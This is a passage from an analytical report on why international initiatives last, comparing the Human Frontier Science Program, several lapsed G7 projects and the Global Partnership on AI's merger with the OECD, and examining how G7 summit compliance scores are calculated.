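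Because the lists work through banks, they also have less influence on countries that do little business with foreign banks. A financial centre like Monaco depends on foreign banks, so it has a strong reason to complete its action plan. North Korea does little legitimate business with them. It has faced calls for countermeasures since 2011 and is still on the black list.

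## Funding: why one research programme lasted and other initiatives lapsed

Research grants cost governments far more than reviews of laboratories or bank regulators, and governments have to find the money again every year. The Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP), which pays for basic research in the life sciences, has nevertheless collected contributions from G7 governments since 1989. Three other initiatives from the same group of governments did not last as long: a set of pilot projects on computer networks from 1995, a task force on the digital divide from 2000 and an energy efficiency partnership from 2009. HFSP was the only one of the four with a large budget of its own, which is probably part of the reason it lasted, but the four cases differ in other ways too.

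### One country pays first

The idea came from Japanese officials. In early 1986 Japan's trade and industry ministry announced a plan for international research into human biology, and the country's Science and Technology Agency then made its own proposal, according to Engel's *Japan, Stalled On Frontier Science Plan*. Scientists from the G7 countries endorsed the idea in London in April 1987, two months before the Venice summit.

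Accounts of what happened in Venice differ. In HFSPO's *Three Decades of Unparalleled Success*, a brochure from the organisation that runs the programme, Prime Minister Nakasone proposes the new body and the other leaders welcome it. Engel, writing in the month of the summit, reported that people had expected Nakasone to present an official proposal but that the details stayed secret. In one paragraph far down in the communiqué, the leaders welcomed the initiative, noted that Japan would continue its feasibility study and asked to hear about its progress. Engel's account is probably more accurate because it quotes the text. The other governments left Venice without promising any money.

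Two years later the governments agreed to try the programme for three years. The secretariat opened in Strasbourg in October 1989. The International Human Frontier Science Program Organization (HFSPO) is a non-profit association, and the member governments appoint its trustees. Its first president was a Japanese ambassador, but an American chaired its council of scientists and a former head of the UK Medical Research Council became secretary-general.

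Japan paid almost the whole cost at first. AMED (2024), the Japanese funding agency that passes on the country's contribution, puts Japan's share at about 90 percent for the first three years. A former secretary-general remembered it as 100 percent in a news report reprinted by Life Science Market (2013). AMED's *What is the Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP)?* (2018) lists when each member first paid, which helps to explain the small difference. Only Japan and France paid in 1989. Canada, Germany and Italy began in 1990, the United States and the European Community in 1991, and the United Kingdom in 1992, the year members met in Tokyo to decide whether to continue.

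Japan's money let the other governments see the programme working before they paid much for it. It also removed the need to agree in advance on a scale of contributions, a question the leaders had left open at Versailles.

Japan had its own reasons to be generous. In the 1980s Western governments often accused it of profiting from basic research they had paid for, and funding scientists anywhere in the world was a way to answer that criticism.

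### How the burden shifted

By 2017 Japan had paid 853 million dollars, or 60 percent, of the 1.42 billion that HFSP had received. Japan's share of the annual budget has been below 40 percent since 2014. In 2017 it paid 21 million dollars out of 54 million, followed by the United States with 10 million and the European Commission and Germany with just over 5 million each. Part of the shift came from new members. Australia, South Korea, New Zealand, India, Norway, Singapore, Israel and South Africa have joined since 2004.

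The sharpest change came in 2013. Japan had first agreed to pay 29.5 million dollars for that year but offered only 22.2 million for 2014, a cut of a quarter. Most other members agreed to raise their contributions by 2 to 4 percent. These increases were too small to offset the cut, although Life Science Market describes them as doing so. The other members were to pay about 35 million of the 57 million budget for 2014, so even a 4 percent rise was worth only about 1.3 million, against a cut of 7.3 million. If they had repeated the rise in each of the plan's three years, it would have brought in about 4 million. The exchange rate may explain some of the cut, because the yen fell sharply that year. The programme survived with a somewhat smaller budget.

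Exchange rates have also affected the programme's funding since then. Japan has fixed its contribution in yen since 2019. In dollars, the contribution fell from 21 million in 2018 to about 15.1 million in 2024, mostly because the yen had lost roughly a quarter of its value. Japan was paying nearly as much in yen as before, but HFSPO sets its grants in dollars, so the contribution paid for less.

Contributions are voluntary. Members meet about every three years to agree on a budget plan. HFSPO's *Membership* lists ten of these conferences between 1992 and 2023 and notes that they have "no statutory function". Norway left the programme around 2020 and came back about three years later. This did little harm because Norway had contributed about 1 percent of the budget, but Japan's departure would have removed more than a third.

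At the most recent conference, held in Geneva on 7 July 2026, the 17 members signed a joint communiqué that committed them to the organisation and its "financial sustainability", according to HFSPO's *Key Role of Frontier Life Science Research Reaffirmed by International Commitment* (2026). HFSPO did not announce a sum. The programme still passes the ten-year test, 37 years after its founding.

### What members get for their money

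HFSP supports teams of two to four scientists who work in different countries and have not worked together before. Applicants do not need preliminary data. The team's leader must work in a member country, but the others can work anywhere. Grants last three years and pay 300,000 dollars a year to a team of two, 400,000 to a team of three and 500,000 to a team of four. The programme also pays young researchers to spend three years in a laboratory abroad.

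Selection takes about a year. Teams send a short letter of intent in March, and after a first review the most promising write a full application by the autumn. A committee of scientists makes its choice in January and the trustees approve it in March, according to AMED's *Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP)*. Governments set the budget but don't pick the projects. In 1993 about one applicant in seven won a place on a funded team, compared with 107 out of 3,126, or one in 29, in 2026 (AMED, 2026).

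Members do not receive grants in proportion to their contributions. Japan has paid more than half of the money, but Japanese scientists have won only 11 percent of the places on grant teams since 1990, and 7.5 percent in 2026. Finance ministries in many international programmes would object to such a low return. Japan accepted it from the start, which made it hard for members who paid far less to demand a fixed return.

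The grants also make the programme awkward to stop. Each one runs for three years, so three groups of winners are at work at any time. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 groups contain 307 scientists. Each scientist's share of a team grant is worth between 125,000 and 150,000 dollars a year, which implies yearly commitments of very roughly 40 million dollars, excluding fellowships. A government that wanted to close the programme at once would have to break off projects in its own universities. HFSP's three-year budget plans match the length of its grants, which probably helps to keep members paying.

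HFSPO reports that it has supported more than 9,000 researchers from over 70 countries, 31 of whom later won Nobel Prizes. The Nobel figure is weak evidence that the grants caused discoveries. The first laureate on the list, Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard, received an HFSP grant in 1993 and the prize in 1995 for work on fruit fly embryos she had published in 1980. The list does show that the reviewers chose very good scientists, who might have done well with other money. HFSPO's stronger argument is that more than 95 percent of its grants link scientists on different continents. National agencies mostly pay researchers at home, so many of these teams would have had trouble finding a single funder.

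### The Brussels pilot projects

The European Commission hosted a G7 ministers' conference on the information society in Brussels in February 1995. The ministers launched eleven pilot projects to demonstrate what computer networks could do in fields such as digital libraries, museums, health care, emergency management and online government services. G7 leaders encouraged the work at their Halifax summit that June.

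The projects had no common fund and no legal status. The ministers did not want new institutions and expected the money to come from existing programmes. As at Versailles, one or more governments led each project. Britain, for example, took online government and Canada took emergency management. By the end of the decade the governments had ended the joint effort, and any remaining work continued inside national agencies. Libraries, for instance, went on digitising their collections, but the web was spreading so quickly by then that libraries and ministries would surely have gone online without the G7.

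A lack of money cannot fully explain why the pilots lapsed, because VAMAS also began without a common fund. Unlike the pilots, VAMAS had a memorandum and a steady supply of new materials to test. A demonstration of an online library, for example, has little use once many libraries are online.

### The Digital Opportunity Task Force

The G8 leaders created the Digital Opportunity Task Force (DOT Force) at their Okinawa summit in July 2000 to propose ways of bringing the internet to poorer countries. They asked it to report to the next summit, in Genoa. Its members came from governments, companies, non-profit groups and international organisations, and several represented developing countries. The World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme supplied the secretariat.

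The task force delivered its report and a plan of action in 2001. The leaders endorsed the plan at Genoa and gave the members one more year to start carrying it out. The task force ended after its members reported again to the Kananaskis summit in June 2002. A United Nations task force on information technology, which had begun work in November 2001, took up much of the subject and closed a few years later. Individual projects depended on sponsors. Canada, the host in 2002, paid for a programme called Connectivity Africa and placed it with its own development research agency.

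Plenty of money was available around the time of the summit. Shortly before it, Japan announced 15 billion dollars in public funds over five years to help developing countries with information technology, more than seventeen times what it paid to HFSP between 1989 and 2017. But Japan kept control of the package and planned to provide much of it as loans, so it did not fund the task force or create a programme that other governments could join.

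### The energy efficiency partnership

The International Partnership for Energy Efficiency Cooperation (IPEEC) had more structure. The G8 countries, China, India, South Korea and the European Commission decided to create it in June 2008, and ministers and officials from twelve countries signed its terms of reference in Rome on 24 May 2009. Brazil and Mexico signed, but India did not. Members would exchange information on subjects such as building codes and appliance labels, but would not set standards or targets for one another.

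The International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris agreed to host the secretariat but took no financial risk. Under the hosting agreement, annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 30 November 2009* (2009), members had to cover every cost through voluntary contributions, including the cost of dismissing staff if the arrangement ended. The secretariat was not expected to start until members had secured 1.3 million euros, the IEA's estimate of the cost up to the end of 2010. After that, the IEA could stop hosting if it did not have enough money by 30 September of any year to cover the next. HFSP's contributions are also voluntary, but its members plan three years at a time, and its secretariat belongs to an organisation that exists only to run the programme.

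IPEEC's terms of reference ran for ten years unless members extended or ended them. The G20, a larger group that includes the main emerging economies, adopted energy efficiency plans in 2014 and 2016 and chose IPEEC to coordinate both, according to T&D World's *Advancing Energy Efficiency on the Global Agenda*. In February 2019, three months before the term ran out, members extended it only to 31 December of that year, as the Council of the European Union recorded. IPEEC presented a report to G20 ministers in Japan that June, according to IISD's *G20 Countries Seek to Accelerate Energy Efficiency Progress Through Cooperation* (2019). It closed six months later.

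On 1 December 2021, 23 months after IPEEC closed, the IEA launched the Energy Efficiency Hub, a similar platform with 16 members. The members listed in IEA's *Energy Efficiency Hub launched to boost cooperation on world's 'first fuel'* include all of IPEEC's twelve founding countries except Italy and Mexico. Two of the Hub's first working groups, on efficient appliances and on lists of the best technologies, had belonged to IPEEC. Members had evidently not lost interest in the subject. It is unclear why they let IPEEC close before they had a replacement. The IEA already ran a large efficiency programme of its own, so some governments may have doubted that they needed a separate partnership in the same building.

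### Does money explain survival?

| | Human Frontier Science Program | Brussels pilot projects | DOT Force | IPEEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1989 to the present | 1995 to the late 1990s | 2000–2002 | 2009–2019 |
| Dedicated money | Pooled budget, 54 million dollars in 2017 | None | None of its own | Small secretariat budget |
| Legal form | Non-profit association | None | None | Non-binding terms of reference |
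| Host body | Its own organisation in Strasbourg | None; lead governments | World Bank and UN Development Programme | IEA |
| Fixed end date | Three years at first, renewed since | No exact date, but meant as pilots | Next summit, extended by a year | Ten years, extended by seven months |
| Who paid after the founding presidency | Japan about 90 percent at first, other members most of it since 2014 | National agencies and the European Community, from existing programmes | Sponsors of individual projects | Members, voluntarily |

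HFSP had the largest budget of the four initiatives in the table and was the only one to survive, but it also had advantages in legal form and purpose, so money may not be the only reason it lasted. Other survivors, such as VAMAS and the satellite committee, had no comparable budget. Funding also does not guarantee useful work, as the early troubles of the Global Partnership on AI showed.

An initiative's purpose matters more than the table suggests. HFSP exists to give out grants, so without money it would have nothing to do. The other three mainly brought people together to exchange information or write plans, which required only a few staff and travel budgets. More money might have kept the IPEEC secretariat open, but members would still have needed a reason to attend. The DOT Force could easily have closed on the same day even with ample funding.

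Governments may also keep paying for HFSP because it already works, but that cannot explain the earliest funding. Japan paid about 90 percent of the cost from 1989 to 1991, before any grant could have produced results. Britain waited until 1992, and the first members from outside the G7 and Switzerland joined only in 2004, when the programme had a reputation and several Nobel laureates. Japan's early money probably sustained HFSP until it had results, and the programme's record then attracted later contributors.

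Nobody can say whether the programme would have started without Japan's offer, since the other six governments never had to decide whether to start it on their own. There is some evidence that they would not have. After Venice they asked only for news of a feasibility study, and five of them paid nothing until at least 1990.

### Planned endings and failures

The DOT Force had a question to answer by a set date. It met the deadline, spent an extra year finding sponsors and then lapsed, but its members had done what they promised. That does not show that its plan brought many people online, and mobile phones probably did far more.

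The Brussels projects are harder to judge because they were pilots. Pilots are meant to be temporary, but people normally run them to decide whether to build something larger. The governments never made that decision jointly, and each went its own way. The projects may have taught the agencies involved something useful, but they led to no further international commitment.

IPEEC technically passes the ten-year test, since it reached its tenth anniversary on 24 May 2019 and closed seven months later. Its work can hardly be considered complete, because its members still needed to save energy, and the creation of the Hub suggests that they knew this. The members planned its end date but probably not the gap that followed. A fixed term lets a government stop paying without arguing that anything went wrong, and the other members may not object strongly enough to prevent it.

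HFSP also began with a fixed term, but a much shorter one. Its members had to decide after three years whether to continue, and they have had to decide again at every conference since. Any of these decisions could have ended the programme. The repeated renewals are better evidence of support than an open-ended mandate would be, although some governments may simply find it embarrassing to be the first large contributor to leave. The Energy Efficiency Hub will reach its tenth year in December 2031.

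## The Global Partnership on AI, from 2018 to its merger with the OECD

Canada and France created the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) much as Japan had created the Human Frontier Science Program, by proposing it around a G7 summit and paying for most of the early work. Japan's partners gradually took over much of the cost, but GPAI's partners did not, and GPAI merged with the OECD's AI programme four years after its launch. GPAI is the closest precedent for today's AI bodies because it covered the same technology and involved many of the same governments.

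### A climate panel for AI

On 7 June 2018, just before Canada hosted the G7 summit in Charlevoix, Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau and French president Emmanuel Macron announced that they wanted an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. According to Simonite's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (2020), they modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Under the mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published that December, the panel would analyse AI to guide policy and write reports and assessments at its members' request.

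The most detailed account of what went wrong is the Brookings paper by Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD official, though it dates Canada's and France's G7 presidencies a year too early, to 2017 and 2018. Canada presided in 2018, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), and France in 2019. The plan had an unusual advantage because two hosts in a row wanted it. When Macron's summit met in Biarritz in August 2019, every G7 member supported the panel except the United States, which held the next presidency in 2020.

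White House officials feared that the group would harm American technology companies, although it could not regulate them, according to TNW's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020). Wyckoff adds that the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, and that US membership led to the change of name. But the name probably changed first, since Simonite reported in January 2020 that the body was already called the Global Partnership on AI while the United States was still refusing to join. The other governments had presumably changed the name in the hope of persuading the Americans.

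Cédric O, the French digital minister, argued that January that Western countries needed common rules if they did not want a Chinese model of AI. By May the White House was making a similar argument. Michael Kratsios, its chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's use of technology against civil liberties (*US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, WIC News, 2020). Negotiators had also narrowed the group's scope. Kratsios said the Americans had worked hard to make clear that it "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

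The 2018 mandate was to produce analysis to guide AI policy. In the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the governments instead promised to support research and "applied activities" that would bring theory and practice closer together. Regular scientific assessment, the main reason for imitating the climate panel, was dropped before the launch. Governments returned to that idea in 2023, when they commissioned the International AI Safety Report.

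The G7 technology ministers agreed to start the partnership on 28 May 2020, and fifteen founding members launched it on 15 June. They were the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. The OECD had agreed to host the secretariat but had not yet settled the arrangements, and the EU was still completing its accession.

### Who decided and who paid

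Macron had announced the basic design in October 2019, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a reposted French press release. One expert centre would be in Paris and one in Montreal, with the secretariat at the OECD. A project then went through roughly these stages:

1. Governments nominated experts, and some experts applied by themselves. They joined one of four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.
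2. The groups proposed projects for a yearly work plan, which went to the GPAI Council for approval. The Council met at two levels, ministers and officials, and a smaller steering committee carried out its instructions between meetings.
3. One of the centres supplied staff and research support. The Montreal centre, a non-profit organisation called CEIMIA, served the first two working groups, and Inria, the French computer science institute, served the other two.
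4. The experts and their centre delivered a report or tool, which they often presented at GPAI's annual summit.

The OECD secretariat supported the governing bodies but did not run the projects. GPAI was legally distinct from the OECD's own AI work, which had a separate staff and expert network.

Members had considerable formal control through the Council, which, according to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, had the final say on major decisions and could admit new members by a two-thirds vote. But Canada and France provided the regular project funding. In late 2023, GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) listed 25 projects for the following year, twelve of them new, and invited governments to adopt new proposals because these needed more money than Canada and France were providing. Governments could vote for a project that nobody had the funds or staff to carry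 out.

Wyckoff argues that the two centres left other countries with no clear way to contribute, and that governments found it nearly impossible to give money to a centre in another country. The second claim is too strong. The *Activity Report* (2025) of CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, covers the period to March 2024 and lists 3.3 million Canadian dollars from the United Kingdom for work on data justice and data trusts, and another 2.1 million over three years for a climate database. Singapore gave 1.5 million for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies. Together the two governments supplied 6.9 million, nearly twice the 3.5 million or so that CEIMIA had put into its projects as seed money.

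Foreign governments could therefore fund particular projects, at least in Montreal, though some of the money went to CEIMIA's own portfolio rather than GPAI's. This funding did not give the British or Singaporean government a say in the centre's general budget or staffing. Although GPAI had 29 members by then, only two governments besides Canada's and France's appear as large donors, which suggests that members could fund projects this way but few wanted to.

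A government could also gain influence by paying for its own centre. In December 2023, members appointed a third centre, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology in Tokyo, to support work on generative AI. This was three and a half years after the partnership launched, and the agreement on the secretariat was due to expire that month.

### Two accounts of what went wrong

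Wyckoff blames GPAI's budget and mission as well as its structure. To attract members, the founders had let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. This made income uncertain, and staff left often. Wyckoff concludes that a new international body needs at least five to seven million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

Wyckoff does not break down that estimate, but it can be compared with GPAI's own figures. In a concept note on its future, GPAI (2024) put the contribution to the secretariat at 54,000 euros, apparently per member per year. If all 29 members had paid that amount, the secretariat would have received about 1.6 million euros, or roughly a third of Wyckoff's lower figure. This comparison understates GPAI's funding, because Canada, France and later Japan paid for the centres separately.

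The estimate also doesn't apply to every initiative, since the Versailles materials project has lasted without a central budget. But few ministries needed GPAI's reports as much as national laboratories needed the project's test methods, so GPAI had to pay people to produce its reports.

Wyckoff writes that experts joined GPAI expecting to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European governments insisted that policy belonged to officials at places like the OECD and that GPAI should supply practical tools. According to Wyckoff, the experts became frustrated, and few useful results followed. The difference between the 2018 mandate and the 2020 statement supports this account of the disagreement over GPAI's mission, as does Kratsios's remark about what the Americans had negotiated. Anyone who had followed the project since Charlevoix could easily have expected a policy panel.

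Wyckoff's paper correctly describes the OECD as filling the gap that GPAI left, with a definition of AI, a classification scheme and work on AI incidents. Its view of the OECD still needs more caution, because Wyckoff, as a former OECD official, would be expected to notice this work, and the paper appeared two months after the OECD had taken GPAI in.

The experts gave a more positive account. Inma Martinez, who chaired the group of about 150, wrote in the 2023 annual report that members had delivered 18 projects that year. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the American delegation encouraged her to change the group's plans and analyse generative AI quickly. The experts met with governments on 15 May 2023. Days later, the G7 leaders in Hiroshima called on GPAI to run practical projects on generative AI, so they evidently still thought the partnership could be useful.

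Even so, parts of the experts' report support Wyckoff's view. Martinez attributed the group's quick reaction to a direct relationship with one member government, and wanted a regular procedure for such contact. Such a procedure would hardly have been necessary if experts and officials had been working closely together. In September 2023 the experts and centres held a workshop in Montreal to plan new projects, which produced 44 proposals. Members had named climate as one of GPAI's four priorities, but the organisers cancelled the session on climate change because too few people were interested.

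The dispute over useful results is harder to settle. CEIMIA counted 50 deliverables from 28 projects by March 2024. A year later, its *Rapport d'activités* (2025) put the total at 87 and reported that more than 60 organisations had tested or adopted results since 2021. That is fewer than one organisation per deliverable, though adoption by one ministry could matter more than many small ones. The count comes from the centre that ran the projects, and it includes work outside GPAI. Without an independent study of who used the results, Wyckoff's "dearth of useful outputs" remains the judgement of one well-placed observer. The evidence on structure is much better because it rests on who signed the agreements and who provided the money.

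### The hosting agreement runs out

Canada, France and the OECD signed the memorandum of understanding that placed GPAI's secretariat at the OECD. None of GPAI's other members signed it, whereas every founding member of the Versailles materials project was a party to that project's memorandum. GPAI's agreement was due to end in December 2023.

Members tried to negotiate a new memorandum during 2023 but failed. The secretariat did not explain why in its 2024 concept note for members. Members supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, and set up a small working group to find a lasting arrangement. Eighteen of the 29 members took part at first, and the group met five times between January and May.

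On 7 March the Executive Council, the officials' level of GPAI's Council, received two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint partnership with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. The officials chose the joint partnership that day. Leaving the OECD would have required GPAI to find another host, staff and legal base in less than four months, so the deadline probably had a strong influence on their choice.

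The rest of the bargaining was about control. In June the officials approved the plan on condition that it explained the role of the expert centres more clearly. One member, unnamed in the note, also asked for clearer wording on equal treatment and budget oversight. These questions mattered most to the six members outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The officials agreed on the final text on 26 June. Ministers had until 28 June, two days before the extension ended, to object, and silence counted as approval.

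GPAI's members avoided a gap like the one between the energy efficiency partnership IPEEC and its successor, which opened almost two years after IPEEC closed. India, then GPAI's chair, announced the merger at a meeting in New Delhi on 3–4 July. The new partnership had 44 member countries, according to the OECD (2024).

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 15 in 2020, 29 by 2024, including the EU | 44 countries in 2024, 46 in 2026, plus the EU |
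| New members | Two-thirds vote | Consensus |
| Secretariat | Hosted by the OECD, separate from its AI programme | OECD staff under OECD rules |
| Money for the secretariat | Mainly voluntary contributions | Mainly the OECD's core budget; 20,000 euros a year from each member outside the OECD |
| Experts | About 150 | More than 500, including the OECD's own network |
| Expert centres | Ran the working groups' projects | Propose projects and run their own, with national money |

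GPAI's growth from 29 to 44 members is less impressive than it looks, because the plan brought in every OECD country. Sixteen of them had never joined GPAI, based on a comparison with the earlier members listed in Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*.

The six other countries gained an equal vote in the Plenary, the main working body, and their fees fell to 20,000 euros a year each. These fees total 120,000 euros a year, so the OECD's members now pay almost the whole cost of the secretariat. The new partnership approves its own budget, but this is part of the overall OECD budget, which the OECD Council adopts, and the six have no vote in the Council.

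Canada, France and Japan kept their centres, but the centres no longer manage the main work programme. Each centre has a seat on the steering group and can observe the Plenary. Projects that the Plenary approves carry the GPAI and OECD logos. Projects outside the official programme use a related but distinct brand, get no money from the partnership's budget and are open to members' comments for three weeks beforehand.

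### What the merged body has produced

The ministers of the merged partnership first met in Belgrade in December 2024, according to the OECD's *More partnerships, more insights, better tools*. Singapore and South Korea chaired their next meeting, held alongside the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Malta and Saudi Arabia had just joined, the only countries to do so since the merger. Every applicant must first adhere to the OECD's AI Principles.

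The work ministers discussed in New Delhi consisted mostly of collecting and comparing information. According to the chairs' summary from GPAI (2026), it included a database of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside the partnership. Ministers also wanted more companies to submit reports under the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, and wanted those reports to be easier to access.

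Several of these plans have since led to publications. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (September 2026) draws on interviews with organisations in different regions and industries about how they use and control AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The policy toolkit is online. In November and December the OECD published *Inside AI risk management* and *Governing agentic AI*, the first two analyses of company reports under the second version of the G7 framework. The OECD has produced policy work more steadily than the old partnership did, though it is hard to tell how much of it governments have used.

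The centres continue the applied projects. In the year to March 2025, CEIMIA counted 35 results, including guidelines on how public bodies should explain decisions made with algorithms and a guide for governments that want to share data for AI. Its largest practical success may be Weave, an open database of electricity use built with a British partner and more than £1.2 million from the UK government. Weave holds over two billion rows of smart-meter data from more than two million British homes, and people in more than 40 countries have downloaded its data. In May 2026, CEIMIA announced another planning workshop in Montreal (*Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026).

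### Absorbed or revived?

The ministers' summary of February 2026 called the merger a success and pointed to growing interest in joining. On this view, GPAI has revived, with a stable secretariat, more members, more experts and regular ministerial meetings, and it no longer depends on two governments for its main programme.

"Absorbed" describes what happened to GPAI better than "merged". The OECD already had a policy database, a network of AI experts and a collection of tools for trustworthy AI before 2024, and it would probably have continued all of them without GPAI. The OECD's study of AI agents shows how far the two have combined. The OECD is the listed author, the study belongs to its series of AI papers, and GPAI appears among the keywords. GPAI contributed its name, its experts and a way for countries such as India and Brazil to take part as equals, which they could not do in an ordinary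 OECD committee.

In 2020 the founders chose to have international teams carry out applied projects, and this work now takes place mainly in the three centres. The centres rely on their own governments for regular funding and on outside sponsors for larger projects, as Montreal and Paris did from the start. If Canada or France stopped paying, the merged partnership would not be obliged to replace the money.

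GPAI turns ten in June 2030. Its secretariat will probably still exist then, because closing it would now require the OECD's members to cut part of their own AI programme. The centres are less secure, and one of the Canadian centre's priorities is to diversify its income.

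## How often summit promises are kept and international bodies survive

In 2021 the G7 leaders promised to build support among partners for a human-centred approach to AI, building on GPAI's work. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which grades how far members keep such promises, scored this one at 94 percent. Within three years the OECD had absorbed GPAI. The score covered only governments' actions in the year after the summit, so it could not show whether GPAI would last. Studies of how long international organisations last are more relevant to that question, but they provide little evidence about small technical projects.

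### Scoring a promise

The group has published compliance reports since 1996. Its coders follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). They first list every commitment in the summit's documents, meaning every collective promise of future action that is precise enough to measure. They normally count "we pledge" but not "we welcome". They count a pledge to import less energy by saving it and by developing alternatives as two commitments, because it names two policies.

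The group then selects some of these, about twenty in recent years, and looks for public evidence of what the seven countries and the European Union did before the next summit. Each member gets one of three scores:

- **+1** for full or nearly full compliance;
- **0** for work in progress, or if something outside the executive's control blocked it;
- **−1** for failure, or if the analysts find no evidence after searching.

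Suppose that five members score +1, two score 0 and one scores −1. The average is

(5 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × −1) ÷ 8 = +0.5

To turn this into a percentage, the group adds 1, divides by 2 and multiplies by 100, which gives 75 percent.

The percentage is easy to misread because it gives members partial credit for starting work. In this example, only five of the eight members, or 63 percent, kept the promise. If all eight had started work but not finished, the result would be 50 percent. After the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, no member fully kept a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets, but the promise still received 31 percent because five members scored 0 and three scored −1. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an overall result of 80 percent for that summit, but only 106 of the 160 individual scores behind it,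 or 66 percent, were +1, the score for a fully kept promise.

### Results since 1975

The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels developed the original scoring method. They scored 209 promises from the economic communiqués of the first fifteen summits, 1975 to 1989, giving each any value between −1 and +1, and the average was 0.32. Kokotsis and Daniels (1999), in *G8 Summits and Compliance*, took this to mean that governments delivered roughly a third of what they had promised. Toronto's formula would convert the same average to 66 percent.

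Promises on trade and energy scored highest in that study, at 0.73 and 0.66, while promises on inflation and interest rates averaged 0.22. Britain and Canada had the highest scores among countries, and France and the United States the lowest. Small countries did not keep their promises systematically better than large ones.

Ella Kokotsis later studied how well Canada and the United States kept 83 environment and development promises from 1988 to 1995. The average score was 0.43, but aid to Russia scored 0.81 and biodiversity −0.13. Kokotsis and Daniels attributed much of this gap to institutions. Finance ministries already had procedures for following up summit decisions and close links to bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), while environment departments were newer and had less experience with international commitments. The same pattern appears among the satellite agencies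 and police units that kept older summit initiatives going. But some of the gap may reflect how difficult the promises were.

| Study | Promises scored | Average (−1 to +1) | On Toronto's percentage scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Furstenberg and Daniels | 209 economic promises, 1975–89 | 0.32 | 66% |
| Kokotsis | 83 on environment and development, 1988–95, two countries | 0.43 | 72% |
| G7 Research Group, all subjects | 800, from 1975–2025 | 0.56 | 78% |
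| G7 Research Group, Kananaskis | 20, from 2025 | 0.61 | 80% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first study used a continuous scale and each covers different subjects. The long-run Toronto figure comes from *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) and covers about a tenth of the nearly 8,000 commitments that leaders have made. Weighting every year equally would give an average of 71 percent, because the Toronto group has scored only 34 commitments from before 1996 and most did badly. Those early commitments were largely about climate change. The group scored only two of the 39 commitments from 1982, at 20 percent, which is not useful for judging the eighteen technology projects.

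Scores have risen since then, from an average of 73 percent for 1996–2002 to 87 percent for 2019–2025. Governments may have become more reliable, but the mix of promises also changed. Kananaskis was an exception, scoring 12 points below the 2024 summit.

### Promises on AI and digital technology

AI promises appear to be kept better than other summit promises, but the evidence comes from only four of the 57 that G7 leaders made on AI between 2018 and 2024. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) reported average compliance of 92 percent for those four and concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. One of the four, a 2019 promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", scored 100 percent. A more concrete promise from 2018, on retraining workers, scored 75 percent.

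The group has since scored two AI promises from Kananaskis, on helping smaller companies adopt AI and on using AI in energy supply, at 88 percent each. Adding them brings the average to about 91 percent, which still covers only six of the 105 AI commitments made up to 2025. None of the six was mainly about the safety of advanced models.

The wider digital category has more data but less consistent figures. The six digital promises from Kananaskis, which include the two on AI, averaged 91 percent in the final report, up from 83 percent in December 2025. Scott's *G7 France* gives an average of 74 percent for 22 digital promises over the whole history of the G7. But it also gives 72 percent as the lowest result for any year, and several years scored above 90. These numbers cannot all be right, so the 74 percent deserves little weight.

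At Evian, France, in June 2026, the leaders made 172 commitments, which nobody can score yet. By Kirton's count, ten were on children's safety online and none of the others was on AI. The leaders did not reaffirm the 70 commitments on AI and quantum technology made at Kananaskis the year before. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, agrees that the digital share of commitments fell from 47 percent at Kananaskis but considers the substance stronger, citing a working session with the heads of AI companies and an agreement on sharing data and on "impartial evaluations" of AI models. Kirton probably counted this agreement under another heading.

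Only eight of the 172 commitments in the Evian documents have a precise deadline, and the leaders promised to review their own progress on just one subject, cancer. The United States, which holds the presidency in 2027, can therefore drop the AI work without missing a deadline the leaders set.

### What the scores leave out

The average depends on which promises the group assesses. The group tries to cover each summit's main themes, but the coding manual also lets it consider whether members can comply within a year and whether reliable information is available. Both considerations favour quick, visible actions over long-term promises, such as keeping a joint laboratory programme going for a decade.

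Scores based on public evidence can also mislead. A member can score +1 for acting after the summit on something it had already planned, because coders do not have to prove that the promise caused the action. A government that works quietly may get −1 because analysts find no evidence of its actions. Japan had the lowest score on the Kananaskis promises, 65 percent, possibly in part because of which sources the volunteers could find and read.

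The one-year window is the most serious limit for judging durability. When a promise runs for several years, the coders work out how much a member should do in the first year. For example, if leaders promised in 2020 to raise 100 billion dollars by 2025, each member would need to provide its share of 20 billion in the first year. A member that did so would score +1 even if the programme collapsed in its third year.

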